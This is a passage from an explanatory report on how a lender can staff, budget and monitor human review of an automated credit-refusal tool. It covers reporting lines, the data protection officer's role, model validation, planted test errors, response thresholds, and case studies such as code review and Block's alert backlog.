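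| Legal | Chooses the legal ground and negotiates the vendor's contract | Advises when the law or the tool's use changes | Assesses liability and handles claims |
| Data protection officer | Advises on the risk assessment | Monitors compliance with data protection law | Deals with the applicant's data protection questions and the regulator |
| Model-risk staff | Test the model independently | Compare its predictions with what happened | Trace faults in the model |
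| AI committee | Approves or rejects the proposed use | Settles disputes between departments | Considers the most serious cases |
| Internal audit | Checks that approval followed the rules | Inspects the business unit and compliance | Checks that corrections took place |

Lawyers do most of their work before launch, when their choice of legal ground can determine whether a reviewer must see each case in advance. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), legal teams will rarely be solely responsible for oversight, because it also involves operations, data, procurement and customer service. The vendor can supply an override button, but the deployer decides how much time reviewers get and how to measure their productivity.

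After a complaint, the lawyer's job is to protect the lender, so a lawyer is a poor choice to decide the applicant's appeal. Lawyers can also limit who sees test results. Workday's lawyers, for example, curated its bias-testing data, which made the data privileged. The lender should decide before testing starts which results compliance and the reviewers can read.

An AI committee usually consists of department heads. The recruitment company Randstad has a steering committee that makes the main decisions about AI and a separate board that advises on data ethics, according to Fuelle and Sentinella's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, published the report with the governance software company Credo AI. Approving a tool doesn't count as human involvement in the decisions it later makes. Shoosmiths distinguishes people who choose tools at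 that level from the "practical decision maker" who corrects individual outputs. A committee also shouldn't hold the power to stop a tool. If the lender's committee met once a month, the tool would refuse 2,500 people between meetings.

### The data protection officer

The data protection officer (DPO) has legal protection that reviewers lack. Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR, which also appear in the UK version, require a DPO in public authorities and in organisations whose core work involves regular, systematic monitoring of people on a large scale. European regulators cite credit scoring as an example of such monitoring, so a lender with 120,000 applicants a year almost certainly needs a DPO.

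The organisation must give the data protection officer (DPO) the resources to do the job and keep their knowledge up to date, give them access to the data and systems, and let them report directly to the highest level of management. It may not tell the DPO how to carry out the role's legal tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for doing so. The law does not specify how many hours or how much money the DPO must have. A DPO who thinks the resources are too small can tell the board, and rejecting a written request for more would look bad for the organisation in an investigation.

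Before launch, the lender must complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to individuals. Article 35 requires one for extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The head of lending must ask for the DPO's advice but should sign the assessment personally, because the lender, not the DPO, is responsible for the processing. If the head of lending rejects the advice, the file should include the reasons. If the assessment shows a high risk that the lender can't reduce, the lender must consult the regulator before launch.

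A data protection officer (DPO) can hold another job only if the two don't conflict. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the CJEU held that a conflict may exist where the other job involves deciding why and how personal data is processed. Belgium's regulator fined a telecoms company €50,000 in 2020 because its DPO also headed compliance, risk management and audit. UK courts don't have to follow either decision, but the UK GDPR has the same wording on conflicts.

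If a lender put the reviewers under the DPO to give them some of the DPO's independence, the DPO would be running the work that the DPO is legally required to monitor.

### Effective challenge

American bank supervisors call the proper checking of a model "effective challenge". On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. They need the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made.

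Influence is the easiest of these to forget. A consultant may understand the lender's model and have no stake in it, but their challenge has no effect if the head of lending can ignore their report.

In a bank this work falls to model-risk staff. Before a model is first used, they normally validate it by examining its design and data and testing its results. Once it is in use, they compare its predictions with what happens. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before it has been validated, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Internal audit generally shouldn't repeat the validation but should judge whether it was rigorous. The agencies warn that the people who build models and those who validate them can have conflicting incentives. They don't insist on separate departments, however, and say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than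 on how the bank is organised.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than US$30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time (*Bulletin 2026-13*, 2026). American banks therefore face fewer written expectations about credit scores than they did a year ago, although supervisors can still act against them for unsafe practices.

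An organisation that borrowed the agencies' definition of a model would miss some dangerous software, because the definition excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. It would probably have excluded Michigan's logic trees, and the agency that used them had to reverse about 44,000 fraud findings. Validation also tests only the model, not the people who check its output. A validator could approve the lender's tool, knowing that 6% of its refusals are wrong, without asking how many of the 1,800 wrong refusals the reviewers catch.

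The April guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC covered on 4 November 2026 in a framework for its examiners. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the framework requires reviewers to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or halt the system's actions. Clicking a button to approve them is not necessarily meaningful oversight. The capacity requirement is partly a budget question, since even a qualified reviewer can't do this with two minutes per file.

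Examiners may look more closely at real-time credit decisions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that records of approvals and interventions can help a bank show that its oversight worked. The OCC's framework creates no new duties, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. However, the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI, including the use of kill switches, in every routine examination, according to a Reuters report cited in Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026).

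### Where the reviewers sit

The lender could employ its reviewers in the lending department, a central review team or compliance, or it could hire a contractor. The work takes 2,950 hours a year in each case. The costs below assume that a central team needs half the time of a manager who costs £70,000, that a compliance officer costs £65,000, and that a contractor charges £40 for each estimated hour of work. The lender's own staff would recheck a tenth of the contractor's work.

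| Home | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Business unit | 3 × £50,000 | £150,000 |
| Central review team | 3 × £50,000 + £35,000 | £185,000 |
| Compliance | 3 × £65,000 | £195,000 |
| Contractor | 2,950 × £40 + 295 × £50 | £132,750 |

*The business unit* needs no extra manager, and its reviewers sit beside people who know the loan policy. But the head of lending wants applications cleared quickly and will be tempted to borrow the reviewers in a busy month, which could go unnoticed because one person controls both budgets. The outcome the unit prefers depends on the business. A lending department with a sales target gains from overturning refusals, including correct ones, while an insurer's claims department gains from letting refusals stand.

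*A central review team* handles cases from several departments, so the lender's reviewers could also check frozen accounts and reduced credit limits when few loan files come in. Its manager has no loan target. However, the team's decisions can gradually depart from the lending policy, and its budget is easy to cut because no department loses income when it shrinks. Charging each department for its reviews would show what they cost, but departments would then save money by sending fewer files.

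*Compliance* already has independence and senior managers' attention. Its staff tend to be cautious and may uphold too many refusals, because the accounts show loans that broke the lender's policy but not applicants who were wrongly refused. If compliance did the reviews, it could no longer test them, and the lender would have to pay someone else to do that. Using compliance officers for the first few weeks after launch, while the lender recruits reviewers, is easier to defend than a permanent arrangement.

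*A contractor* costs the least before counting missed errors, and can add staff quickly. If it charges £10 per file for a 15-minute review, it earns £40 an hour by taking the full time and £80 by taking half. It saves £17,250 a year compared with the lending department, which equals the losses of about 29 wrongly refused applicants at £600 each. The riskiest refusals contain 1,080 errors, so the saving disappears if reviewers catch about 47% of them instead of 50%.

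The contract must also let the contractor's reviewers change decisions. If they can only recommend changes and a busy lending manager approves everything in bulk, the lender has paid for a second layer of decision support. The ICO's audit guidance page *Human review* tells organisations that outsource reviews to check that the contractor does them at the right stage and as directed. It also tells them to keep the vendor's review process separate from the deployer's, so the company that sold the tool shouldn't supply the lender's reviewers.

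For this lender, the central team looks like the best choice. It costs £35,000 more than the lending department would, which equals the losses of about 58 applicants. The extra cost is justified if independence raises the catch rate on the riskiest files from 50% to a little over 55%. Nobody seems to have measured catch rates under different reporting lines, so this is a judgement about incentives. An organisation with only one automated tool and a careful head of department could reasonably choose otherwise.

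### Targets, authority and the reviewer's manager

Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop* asks whether an organisation pays its staff to make sure the system runs well or to reach output goals. Staff with output goals will give less attention to the system. The lender can predict which parts of a review would suffer.

At 15 minutes each, a reviewer there gets through about 18 files a day. A target of 30 would leave nine minutes per file, and a reviewer could meet it by never phoning applicants or writing down reasons, while the manager's report would still show a productive team.

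Agreement targets cause harm more directly. Reviewers who catch half the errors among the 6,000 riskiest refusals make 540 correct overrides. If they also overturn 2% of the correct refusals, they make about 98 wrong ones, and so disagree with the tool in nearly 11% of cases. A 95% agreement target would allow only 300 overrides, so at least 240 wrongly refused applicants would lose a correction that reviewers would otherwise have made. The limit that UnitedHealth's managers allegedly set, within 1% of the tool's prediction, would leave even less room for corrections.

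A UK reviewer who reports a breach of the law may have whistleblower protection, but overriding the tool probably doesn't qualify. The lender can protect reviewers who do so by copying the EU's rule for platforms into its own policy, so that managers may not punish anyone for an override. The ICO wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and wants job descriptions to show the reporting lines. It also wants manageable caseloads and enough staff to give each case proper time.

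Managers still need a way to deal with a reviewer who is careless or very slow. They can have a colleague decide some of that person's files again and discuss the differences. The ICO also recommends a process for reopening decisions in case one reviewer has made serious mistakes. Average times are useful for planning how many people the team needs, and a manager should talk to a reviewer who takes 30 minutes where others take 15. Problems start when time per file affects anyone's pay, including the manager's. If a manager gets a bonus for low cost per file, the team will soon work out that the manager wants files done quickly, even without a formal target.

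### What surveys show about AI governance teams

The available surveys mostly describe AI governance teams, which write policies and assess tools, rather than the reviewers who read cases. They still give some idea of how much money and seniority organisations devote to the subject.

Fuelle and Sentinella used a spring 2024 survey with more than 670 respondents in 45 countries. Of the respondents' organisations, 77% were working on AI governance and about 39% had a committee for it. The most senior person responsible reported to the head of legal in 23% of cases, the chief executive in 17% and the chief information officer in 14%. Among organisations where privacy or legal and compliance led the work, 66% had an AI governance budget below US$100,000, which wouldn't pay for two of the lender's reviewers. The median privacy budget was US$375,000, according to the IAPP's *Privacy Governance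 Report 2024*.

About 78% of respondents said they needed between one and ten people for AI governance over the next year. The average was 9.8, though a few very large organisations probably raised it. Only 10 of 671 respondents said they needed nobody, yet just 8% were recruiting an AI governance professional. Fuelle and Sentinella sometimes describe the figures as the total number of people needed and sometimes as additional staff, so the size of the shortage is unclear.

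Much of the AI governance work seems to have gone to existing staff. In the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, 80% of respondents had taken on duties beyond privacy, and 68% of those had taken on AI governance, which is more than half of all respondents. The median privacy team shrank from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026, according to ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. Half of ISACA's respondents expected their privacy budget to fall over the next year. An organisation that adds AI governance to its DPO's duties while cutting the DPO's team will find it hard to argue that it has provided adequate resources.

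*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) describes a more recent survey by IANS, a security research company, and the recruiter Artico Search. All 514 respondents to the AI questions were chief information security officers (CISOs). Depending on company size, 15% to 19% said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others had a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

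Schellman (2026) surveyed 525 American professionals who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI. Ninety per cent said their organisation had funded AI governance, and 74% thought it could pass an AI compliance audit, but only 27% called their programme fully mature. Schellman, which sells AI audits, presents the 27% as the share that are really ready. Nobody audited the organisations, so the 74% and the 27% are both respondents' opinions.

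| Survey | Who answered | Most common owner of AI governance or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fuelle and Sentinella | 670+ people in 45 countries | Privacy, and legal and compliance (22% each) |
| Hinton | 249 CISOs, revenue under US$1bn | CISO (26%) |
| Hinton | 192 CISOs, US$1bn to US$10bn | Chief information officer (38%) |
| Hinton | 73 CISOs, US$10bn or more | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) |
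| Schellman | 525 US professionals | Chief information officer or head of IT (37%) |

The answers depend partly on who was surveyed. Privacy ranks near the top in a privacy association's survey, and security chiefs at smaller companies most often name themselves. The sample of the largest companies is too small to rank the leaders, since 22% is 16 people and the chief information officer's 18% is 13.

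Fuelle and Sentinella suggest that privacy or ethics and compliance departments are the better choice to lead. They cite the 67% of respondents with privacy in charge, and 74% with ethics and compliance in charge, who felt confident of complying with the EU's AI Act, compared with 36% of those with IT in charge. But these figures measure confidence rather than actual compliance, and organisations with ethics and compliance in charge were also much larger than average. Respondents in audit were the most likely to have no confidence at all, at 38%. Fuelle and Sentinella treat this as a reason not to put audit in charge, though auditors may be better at noticing problems.

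### What a small organisation can combine

A lender with ten employees can't fill seven roles. One person can handle compliance, legal questions and vendor contracts, with an outside lawyer for difficult points. The GDPR allows an outside data protection officer on a service contract, and a group of companies can share one. American supervisors accept a similar arrangement for banks. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* concludes that a smaller bank can use a leaner framework, as long as validation is technically capable and sufficiently independent.

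Four safeguards are worth keeping even in a tiny firm. The person who upheld a refusal shouldn't decide the appeal, the data protection officer shouldn't decide how the firm uses personal data, the person who chose the tool shouldn't be the only one to test it, and the reviewer's pay shouldn't depend on speed.

None of this costs the small lender much. Suppose it refuses 300 applicants a year. Reading every file at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, or £3,750 at the invented lender's hourly cost. If 4% appeal, it has 12 appeals a year. Two underwriters can hear appeals against each other's decisions, and a firm with only one could pay an outside underwriter for 12 hours. Before renewing the vendor's contract, it could also ask that person to decide 50 refusals afresh, which would take another 12.5 hours.

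Independent review is hard to achieve in a firm whose owner sets the sales target, chose the tool and manages the only reviewer. Changing job titles will not make that reviewer independent. An outside check, with a written report that the owner has to keep, is about the best such a firm can do.

### The lender's allocation

The lender puts its three reviewers in a central team under a review manager, who reports to the operations director. Neither the review manager's bonus nor the director's depends on loan volumes, cost per file or the number of overrides.

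Staff who can stop the tool need a plan for the applications that arrive while it is off. The tool refuses about 115 people each weekday, and three reviewers can read only about 54 files a day between them, even if they drop all their other cases. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback and how long to use it while developers fix the fault. The lender's fallback is to keep the automatic approvals, hold the refusals and tell those applicants that a decision will take longer. Without a fallback, anyone who notices a fault on a Friday afternoon will probably leave the tool running until Monday.

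Complaints also need one owner, because a single letter can start several deadlines. This is the complaints manager, who works to the shortest deadline. The letter may be both a request for human intervention, which the lender must answer within a month, and a complaint under the FCA's rules. Those rules give the lender eight weeks to send a final response before the applicant can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Since June 2026 the lender must also acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days.

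The FCA can also act against the senior manager named as responsible for an area if the lender breaks an FCA rule there and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

| Task | Who does it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the review budget | Review manager | Compliance checks the case numbers and minutes per file |
| Approve the review budget | Board | Only the board can cut it during the year |
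| Answer for the tool's decisions | Head of lending | Includes decisions that no person saw |
| Sign the risk assessment | Head of lending | After written advice from the DPO |
| Validate the model | Outside specialist | Reports to the board as well as to the head of lending |
| Stop the tool | Head of lending, head of compliance or review manager | Any one can stop it, but the heads of lending and compliance must both agree to restart it |
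| Answer complaints | Complaints manager | A reviewer who hasn't seen the file decides the case again |
| Test the reviews | Compliance | Chooses the files, and a senior underwriter outside the team rereads them |
| Audit the whole arrangement | Outside audit firm | Reports to the board |

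## Keeping review adequate after launch

A budget that pays for proper reviews in January can be too small by June because more people apply, the mix of applicants changes or the vendor updates the tool. The lender's review manager needs figures that show such a change within weeks, long before the next audit.

The table uses the design in which reviewers check all 30,000 refusals before they take effect, because its arithmetic is the simplest.

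| Measure | Expected value | Possible meaning of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest waiting file | Up to 5 working days | A rise: more files than review hours |
| Minutes per case | 15 on average | A fall: skipped calls or missing reasons |
| Override rate | About 5% of refusals | A fall: a better tool or rubber-stamping |
| Appeals upheld | The first year's rate | A rise: more missed errors |
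| Planted errors caught | About half | A fall: less careful reading |

The 5% consists of 900 correct overrides and 564 mistaken ones. The five-day limit is the lender's own choice.

The age of the oldest file is a better guide to delays than the average wait. Reviewers who pick the easy files first can keep the average low while a self-employed applicant with six bank accounts waits for weeks. But a short queue doesn't show that review is adequate, since reviewers can shorten it by reading faster. The manager should therefore look at the queue and the minutes spent per case together.

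Average review time can also mislead, because a few files left open over lunch raise it. The share of reviews under five minutes is harder to distort. By the lender's timings, just reading a file takes about five minutes, so a shorter review can hardly be complete.

An upheld appeal points to a missed error only if the first reviewer could have found the mistake. If the applicant sends a new payslip that nobody could have obtained earlier, the first review may have been sound. For each upheld appeal, the lender should record whether the first reviewer could have found the mistake. DLA Piper advises organisations that see repeated successful appeals to fix the underlying fault as well as the individual decisions.

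### What a low override rate means

Suppose reviewers override only 1% of refusals, or 300 a year. The tool may have improved so much that they find little to correct, or they may have stopped looking. Ignoring mistaken overrides, the override rate is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors reviewers catch, so teams that catch very different shares of errors can have the same override rate.

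| | Good tool | Rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals by the tool | 600 (2%) | 1,800 (6%) |
| Overrides | 300 | 300 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 17% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 300 | 1,500 |
| Catches among 100 planted errors | About 50 | About 17 |
| Errors in a random sample of 1,000 refusals | About 20 | About 60 |

Either of the last two rows would be enough to tell the cases apart here, even allowing for chance. Planted errors measure the catch rate, and a random sample that a senior underwriter rereads carefully measures the tool's error rate.

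The lender can plant an error by taking a refusal that the sample proved wrong, changing the name and figures to protect the applicant's privacy, and putting the file in the queue as a new refusal. Three files in ten need a call or an email, so either the mistake has to be visible in the file or somebody has to answer as the applicant. The case software must remove the planted file before it sends a letter or adds the case to the lender's statistics. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted files, but not which ones.

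Reviewing 100 planted errors a quarter takes the lender's reviewers 100 hours a year. If each file takes half an hour to prepare, that adds 200 hours, and the 300 hours cost £15,000 at £50 an hour. Carefully rereading 1,000 sampled refusals costs another £25,000. Together the two checks cost about a tenth of the £412,500 review budget. Planting many more errors would inflate the measured catch rate, as it would in the pilot. The 400 planted files a year are also too few to judge individual reviewers, since each would see only about a dozen a quarter.

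Planted errors are useful only if they are as hard to spot as real ones, which the lender can test from its own figures. If reviewers catch 50% of planted errors and the sample shows that 6% of refusals are wrong, they should correctly override about 3% of refusals. If they correctly override only 1%, the planted errors are probably too easy, or reviewers have learned to recognise them.

High override rates need explaining too. DLA Piper says they can result from a poorly calibrated system, a task too complex for it, inadequate training or a confusing screen. A reviewer who overturned every refusal would catch every planted error, so the lender should also count mistaken overrides, using the second reviews of a random tenth of files.

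### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's checklist of May 2026 includes many of these checks. Its first part covers any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and its second covers systems with staff who can intervene. The lender would use both parts. The EDPS sets no pass mark for any item, so the numbers below are the lender's.

The lender's reviewers each get through about 18 files a day, so 18 is a natural quota for a shift. If refusals rose by a fifth and the team stayed the same size, each reviewer would need to read nearly 22. With a quota, the extra files wait in a queue where a manager can see them.

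Reviewers shouldn't do other work while reviewing a case. At the lender, for example, a reviewer with a file open shouldn't also answer the sales line. If a manager lends reviewers to another team for an afternoon, the manager has to record the hours they were away, or the minutes per case will look longer than they were.

For decisions with legal or other serious effects, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review each case independently, with a record of how often reviewers agree and a set way to settle disagreements. A second full review of every refusal would cost the lender another £375,000 a year. Its current second review of a random tenth of refusals costs £37,500 and provides the agreement rate, but leaves nine in ten refused applicants with a single reviewer.

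The EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly, as long as this harms neither the reviewers' performance nor any individual, and recording how quickly and accurately reviewers respond to each one.

*Sampled logs.* The EDPS wants both positive and negative outcomes in the sample. At the EDPS's example rate of 10%, the lender would reread 12,000 of its 120,000 decisions, which would cost £150,000 at 15 minutes each. The lender could instead read 1,000 refusals and 1,000 approvals, with the approvals adding £12,500. If the tool had become too generous, the approvals would show it before missed payments did.

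Other items help the lender notice gradual decline in the quality of review. Reviewers should sometimes decide cases without the tool, because someone who can no longer judge an application alone cannot correct the tool's decisions. Staff should rotate between tasks to avoid slipping into habit. The lender should also reassess the oversight procedure whenever the tool is updated, and after a failure it should look for the root cause rather than someone to blame.

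The EDPS warns against using a system that needs frequent human intervention, but doesn't say how often is "frequent". The lender's tool wrongly refuses only 1.5% of all applicants, but 18% of the riskiest 6,000 refusals are wrong. Review is most worth its cost for those files, but the warning also applies most clearly to them. The lender could let the tool keep approving such applicants but stop it from refusing them. An underwriter would then decide the remaining cases without starting from a refusal.

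### When refusals outgrow the reviewers

Suppose applications rise by a fifth, to 144,000, and the tool still refuses one in four. Refusals rise from 30,000 to 36,000, and first reviews now need 9,000 hours. If the lender keeps the staff it originally budgeted for, it has only 7,500 hours, so either 6,000 refusals go unreviewed or the time for each review falls from 15 minutes to 12.5.

The tool now makes 2,160 wrong refusals among 36,000 files. If reviewers spend the full 15 minutes on each of 30,000 files and catch half the errors, they correct 900. Reading all 36,000 more quickly would correct more errors only if reviewers still caught more than about 42% of them. The team could measure the catch rate at the faster pace only by planting errors or reviewing files a second time.

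The catch rate could easily fall that far. The lost 2.5 minutes are nearly all of the three minutes allowed for seeking missing facts, the step most likely to reveal information the tool lacked. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, cites research on patent examiners whose promotion cut the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid.

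Naito also points out that organisations see only the errors their reviewers detect. At a catch rate of 42%, the lender's monthly report would still show 75 corrected refusals, but the number of uncorrected wrong refusals would have risen from 900 to 1,260 a year.

The two responses also have different legal consequences. If the lender knows which 6,000 refusals had no review, it can offer those applicants the four safeguards, whereas if it shortens every review, it won't know which reviews still count as meaningful human involvement.

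The growth would put more strain on the three-person team that the lender chose. Appeals would take 1,440 hours instead of 1,200 if people appeal at the same rate, and the lender must review them by law. The random sample would still take 250 hours. That leaves 1,310 of the team's 3,000 hours for the riskiest refusals, which have grown to 7,200 files and need 1,800 hours. At 15 minutes each, 1,960 files would go unread. With 18% of them wrong and a catch rate of one half, about 176 applicants would lose a correction worth £600 each, or about £106,000 in total. Paying for the missing 490 hours would cost £24,500.

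Recruiting once may not be enough. Naito calculates workload as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs, and shows that a workload growing by a constant percentage eventually overtakes capacity growing by a constant amount. In the first design, adding 1.5 reviewers a year to the 7.5 who do first reviews matches growth of 20% in the first year. By the fifth year, the lender would need nearly 19 first reviewers but have 15. Even doubling the team at the start, with no later hiring, would meet demand for less than four years.

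The formula is a warning about budgets that rise by a fixed sum, and Naito hasn't calibrated it against real institutions. He developed it for fields such as patent applications, where the institution can't easily limit how many cases outsiders submit. The lender has more control because it can advertise less, and new loans bring in money that can pay for more reviewers. It can avoid the trap by setting its budget as a rate, such as £13.75 per refusal in the first design. At 36,000 refusals, that gives £495,000 without a new negotiation.

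### Evidence from code review

Software companies already face this problem. Developers propose changes to a program in batches called pull requests, and a colleague normally checks each one before it goes into the product. AI tools now write much of the code, which has increased the number of pull requests but not the number of people available to check them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double output, measured as completed pull requests per engineer, within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month, and the company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times,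 so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The target counted completed requests, so it measured the increase in output but not the change in review.

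Queue age alone can hide delays in human review. During 2025 the slowest tenth of requests came to take more than about 66 hours from start to finish, and the wait shortened in 2026. But for requests that received a human review with comments, the equivalent figure peaked near 114 hours and stayed around 73, above its earlier level of about 63. He and colleagues found that the overall queue had improved because more work bypassed that kind of review. The lender could see the same pattern if it let some files through without review, so it should measure the queue separately for files that receive a full review.

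Other research on code review has mixed findings. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. The median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026, yet people kept reviewing about 80% of the requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Growth in code therefore doesn't always reduce the share that people review. However, the 80% includes any formal review by another person, however brief, so it doesn't show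 whether reviews became less thorough.

When their workload doubled, the reviewers in He and colleagues' study kept up by approving more requests without comment, and they did so without being told to. This behaviour is the finding that applies best to lending. The size of the change applies less well, because the study covered one company that had an unusually strong commitment to AI and deliberately moved part of its review to software. Reviewers may also have read some requests carefully before approving them without comment.

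The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though they caution that their measures miss many defects. These reassuring findings are the least applicable to decisions such as lending, because a software company has tests and customers who complain when a product breaks, whereas few wrongly refused applicants are likely to complain to a lender.

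### Block's unreviewed alerts

Like TD Bank, Block, the American company that runs the payment app Cash App, had analysts who read the alerts from its monitoring software. TD Bank had kept its alerts down by leaving most transactions unmonitored. Block added new monitoring tools but lacked the people to read the extra alerts, which piled up in a queue.

Block's backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which licenses the company. NYDFS blamed the backlog partly on the new tools and partly on Block's failure to predict how many alerts its growing customer base would generate and how many staff it would need.

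Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it. The regulator looked at reports from February 2021 to September 2022 and found that an average of 70 days passed before a case investigation started, and 129 days before Block filed the report. Some reports came more than a year after the alert, and the suspicious activity could continue in the meantime.

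In April 2025 Block agreed to pay US$40 million, without recovering any of it from insurers, and to accept an independent monitor for at least 12 months. The monitor's tasks include judging whether Block's measures will prevent another backlog. NYDFS credited the company with clearing backlogs and hiring more compliance staff. Its superintendent, Adrienne Harris, said that "compliance functions must keep pace with company growth or expansion", according to PYMNTS's *Block Fined $40 Million for Cash App’s Anti-Money Laundering Failures*.

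Block, whose 2023 revenue was US$21.9 billion, could have afforded to read the whole backlog. At an hour per alert, the 169,000 alerts would have taken 169 reviewers a year and cost about £8.5 million at the lender's rates. This cost isn't exactly comparable with the penalty, because the settlement also covered weak identity checks, poor controls on Bitcoin transactions and gaps in cybersecurity.

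Block had a written time limit, and its queue grew anyway. A limit helps only if crossing it obliges a particular person to act.

### Choosing a response

When the lender's refusals reach 36,000, it can slow its intake, add staff, narrow the tool's use or switch it off.

*Slowing intake* to the old level would mean turning away 24,000 applications a year. About 18,000 would have become loans, and at a profit of £200 each the lender would lose £3.6 million. This makes sense only for a short peak, when the lender could, for example, postpone an advertising campaign for a month. The lender could also keep approving loans and let the refusals wait, but people who will be refused need to know quickly so they can try elsewhere.

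*Adding staff* costs £82,500 a year, including second reviews of a tenth of the extra files. This is the obvious choice if the growth looks permanent. But if recruitment and training take four months, 2,000 files will have built up by the time the new reviewers start, and clearing them will take another 500 hours, which costs £25,000. The lender should therefore start recruiting when it forecasts the growth, before a queue forms.

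*Narrowing the tool's use* suits a problem limited to one group of applicants. If the tool misreads the income of self-employed people, who make up a tenth of refusals, the lender can stop it from refusing them and have underwriters decide those 3,600 cases. Each case then takes 20 minutes instead of 15, which adds 300 hours, or £15,000. This corrects the fault but makes the staff shortage slightly worse.

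Switching the tool off entirely would leave staff to decide 144,000 applications by hand. At 15 minutes each, that would take 36 reviewers and cost £1.8 million a year. A full shutdown is an emergency measure, and stopping only the tool's refusals is usually enough.

Reviews tend to get shorter if nobody acts, but shortening them should not be an option unless the board approves it in writing.

The lender sets its thresholds before launch, when nobody has a sales target to defend. It chooses them using its own judgement, and a tool that decided on benefits or medical care would need stricter ones.

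| Threshold | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast work for the next quarter exceeds review hours by 5% | Board | Pay for more staff or narrow the tool's use |
| Oldest file has waited 10 working days | Review manager | Overtime, trained underwriters from other teams or slower intake |
| Average review takes under 13 minutes for a month | Head of compliance | Senior underwriter rereads 50 files, and reviewers go back to the quota |
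| Reviewers catch under 45% of planted errors over two quarters | Heads of lending and compliance | Retrain reviewers, and send them only the riskiest files |
| 10 or more wrong refusals in a monthly sample of 83 | Review manager | Senior underwriter rereads 200 more refusals within a week |
| More than 20 wrong refusals among those 200 | Any of the three people who can stop the tool | Stop all automatic refusals |

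The 45% comes from the earlier calculation of when reviewing an average refusal stops being worth its cost. The lender waits two quarters because a catch rate measured from one quarter's 100 planted errors can be off by ten percentage points.

The monthly sample is small, so the lender uses it to decide when to check more files. If the tool's error rate stayed at 6%, chance would produce ten or more errors in 83 files about once every three years. If the rate doubled, the sample would reach ten errors in just over half of months. Reviewing the extra 200 files takes an underwriter 50 to 100 hours, depending on how carefully they read, and costs at most £5,000. A fault that affects only a few applicants could still go unnoticed, so several errors with the same cause should prompt a search for similar cases even when the total is below ten.

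The head of lending has a say in stopping the tool but shouldn't be able to raise a threshold alone, because slower lending counts against that department. If the board chooses not to pay for more staff, the minutes should record how many refusals will go unreviewed and what the lender will tell those applicants.

Before the tool starts refusing people again, the heads of lending and compliance need to know what caused the fault and when it began. A senior underwriter then reviews a new sample of the refusals the repaired tool would make. The lender also reopens the earlier refusals that the fault affected, and pays for this from the contingency reserve for correcting past errors so that the reviewers' ordinary hours stay free for new cases.
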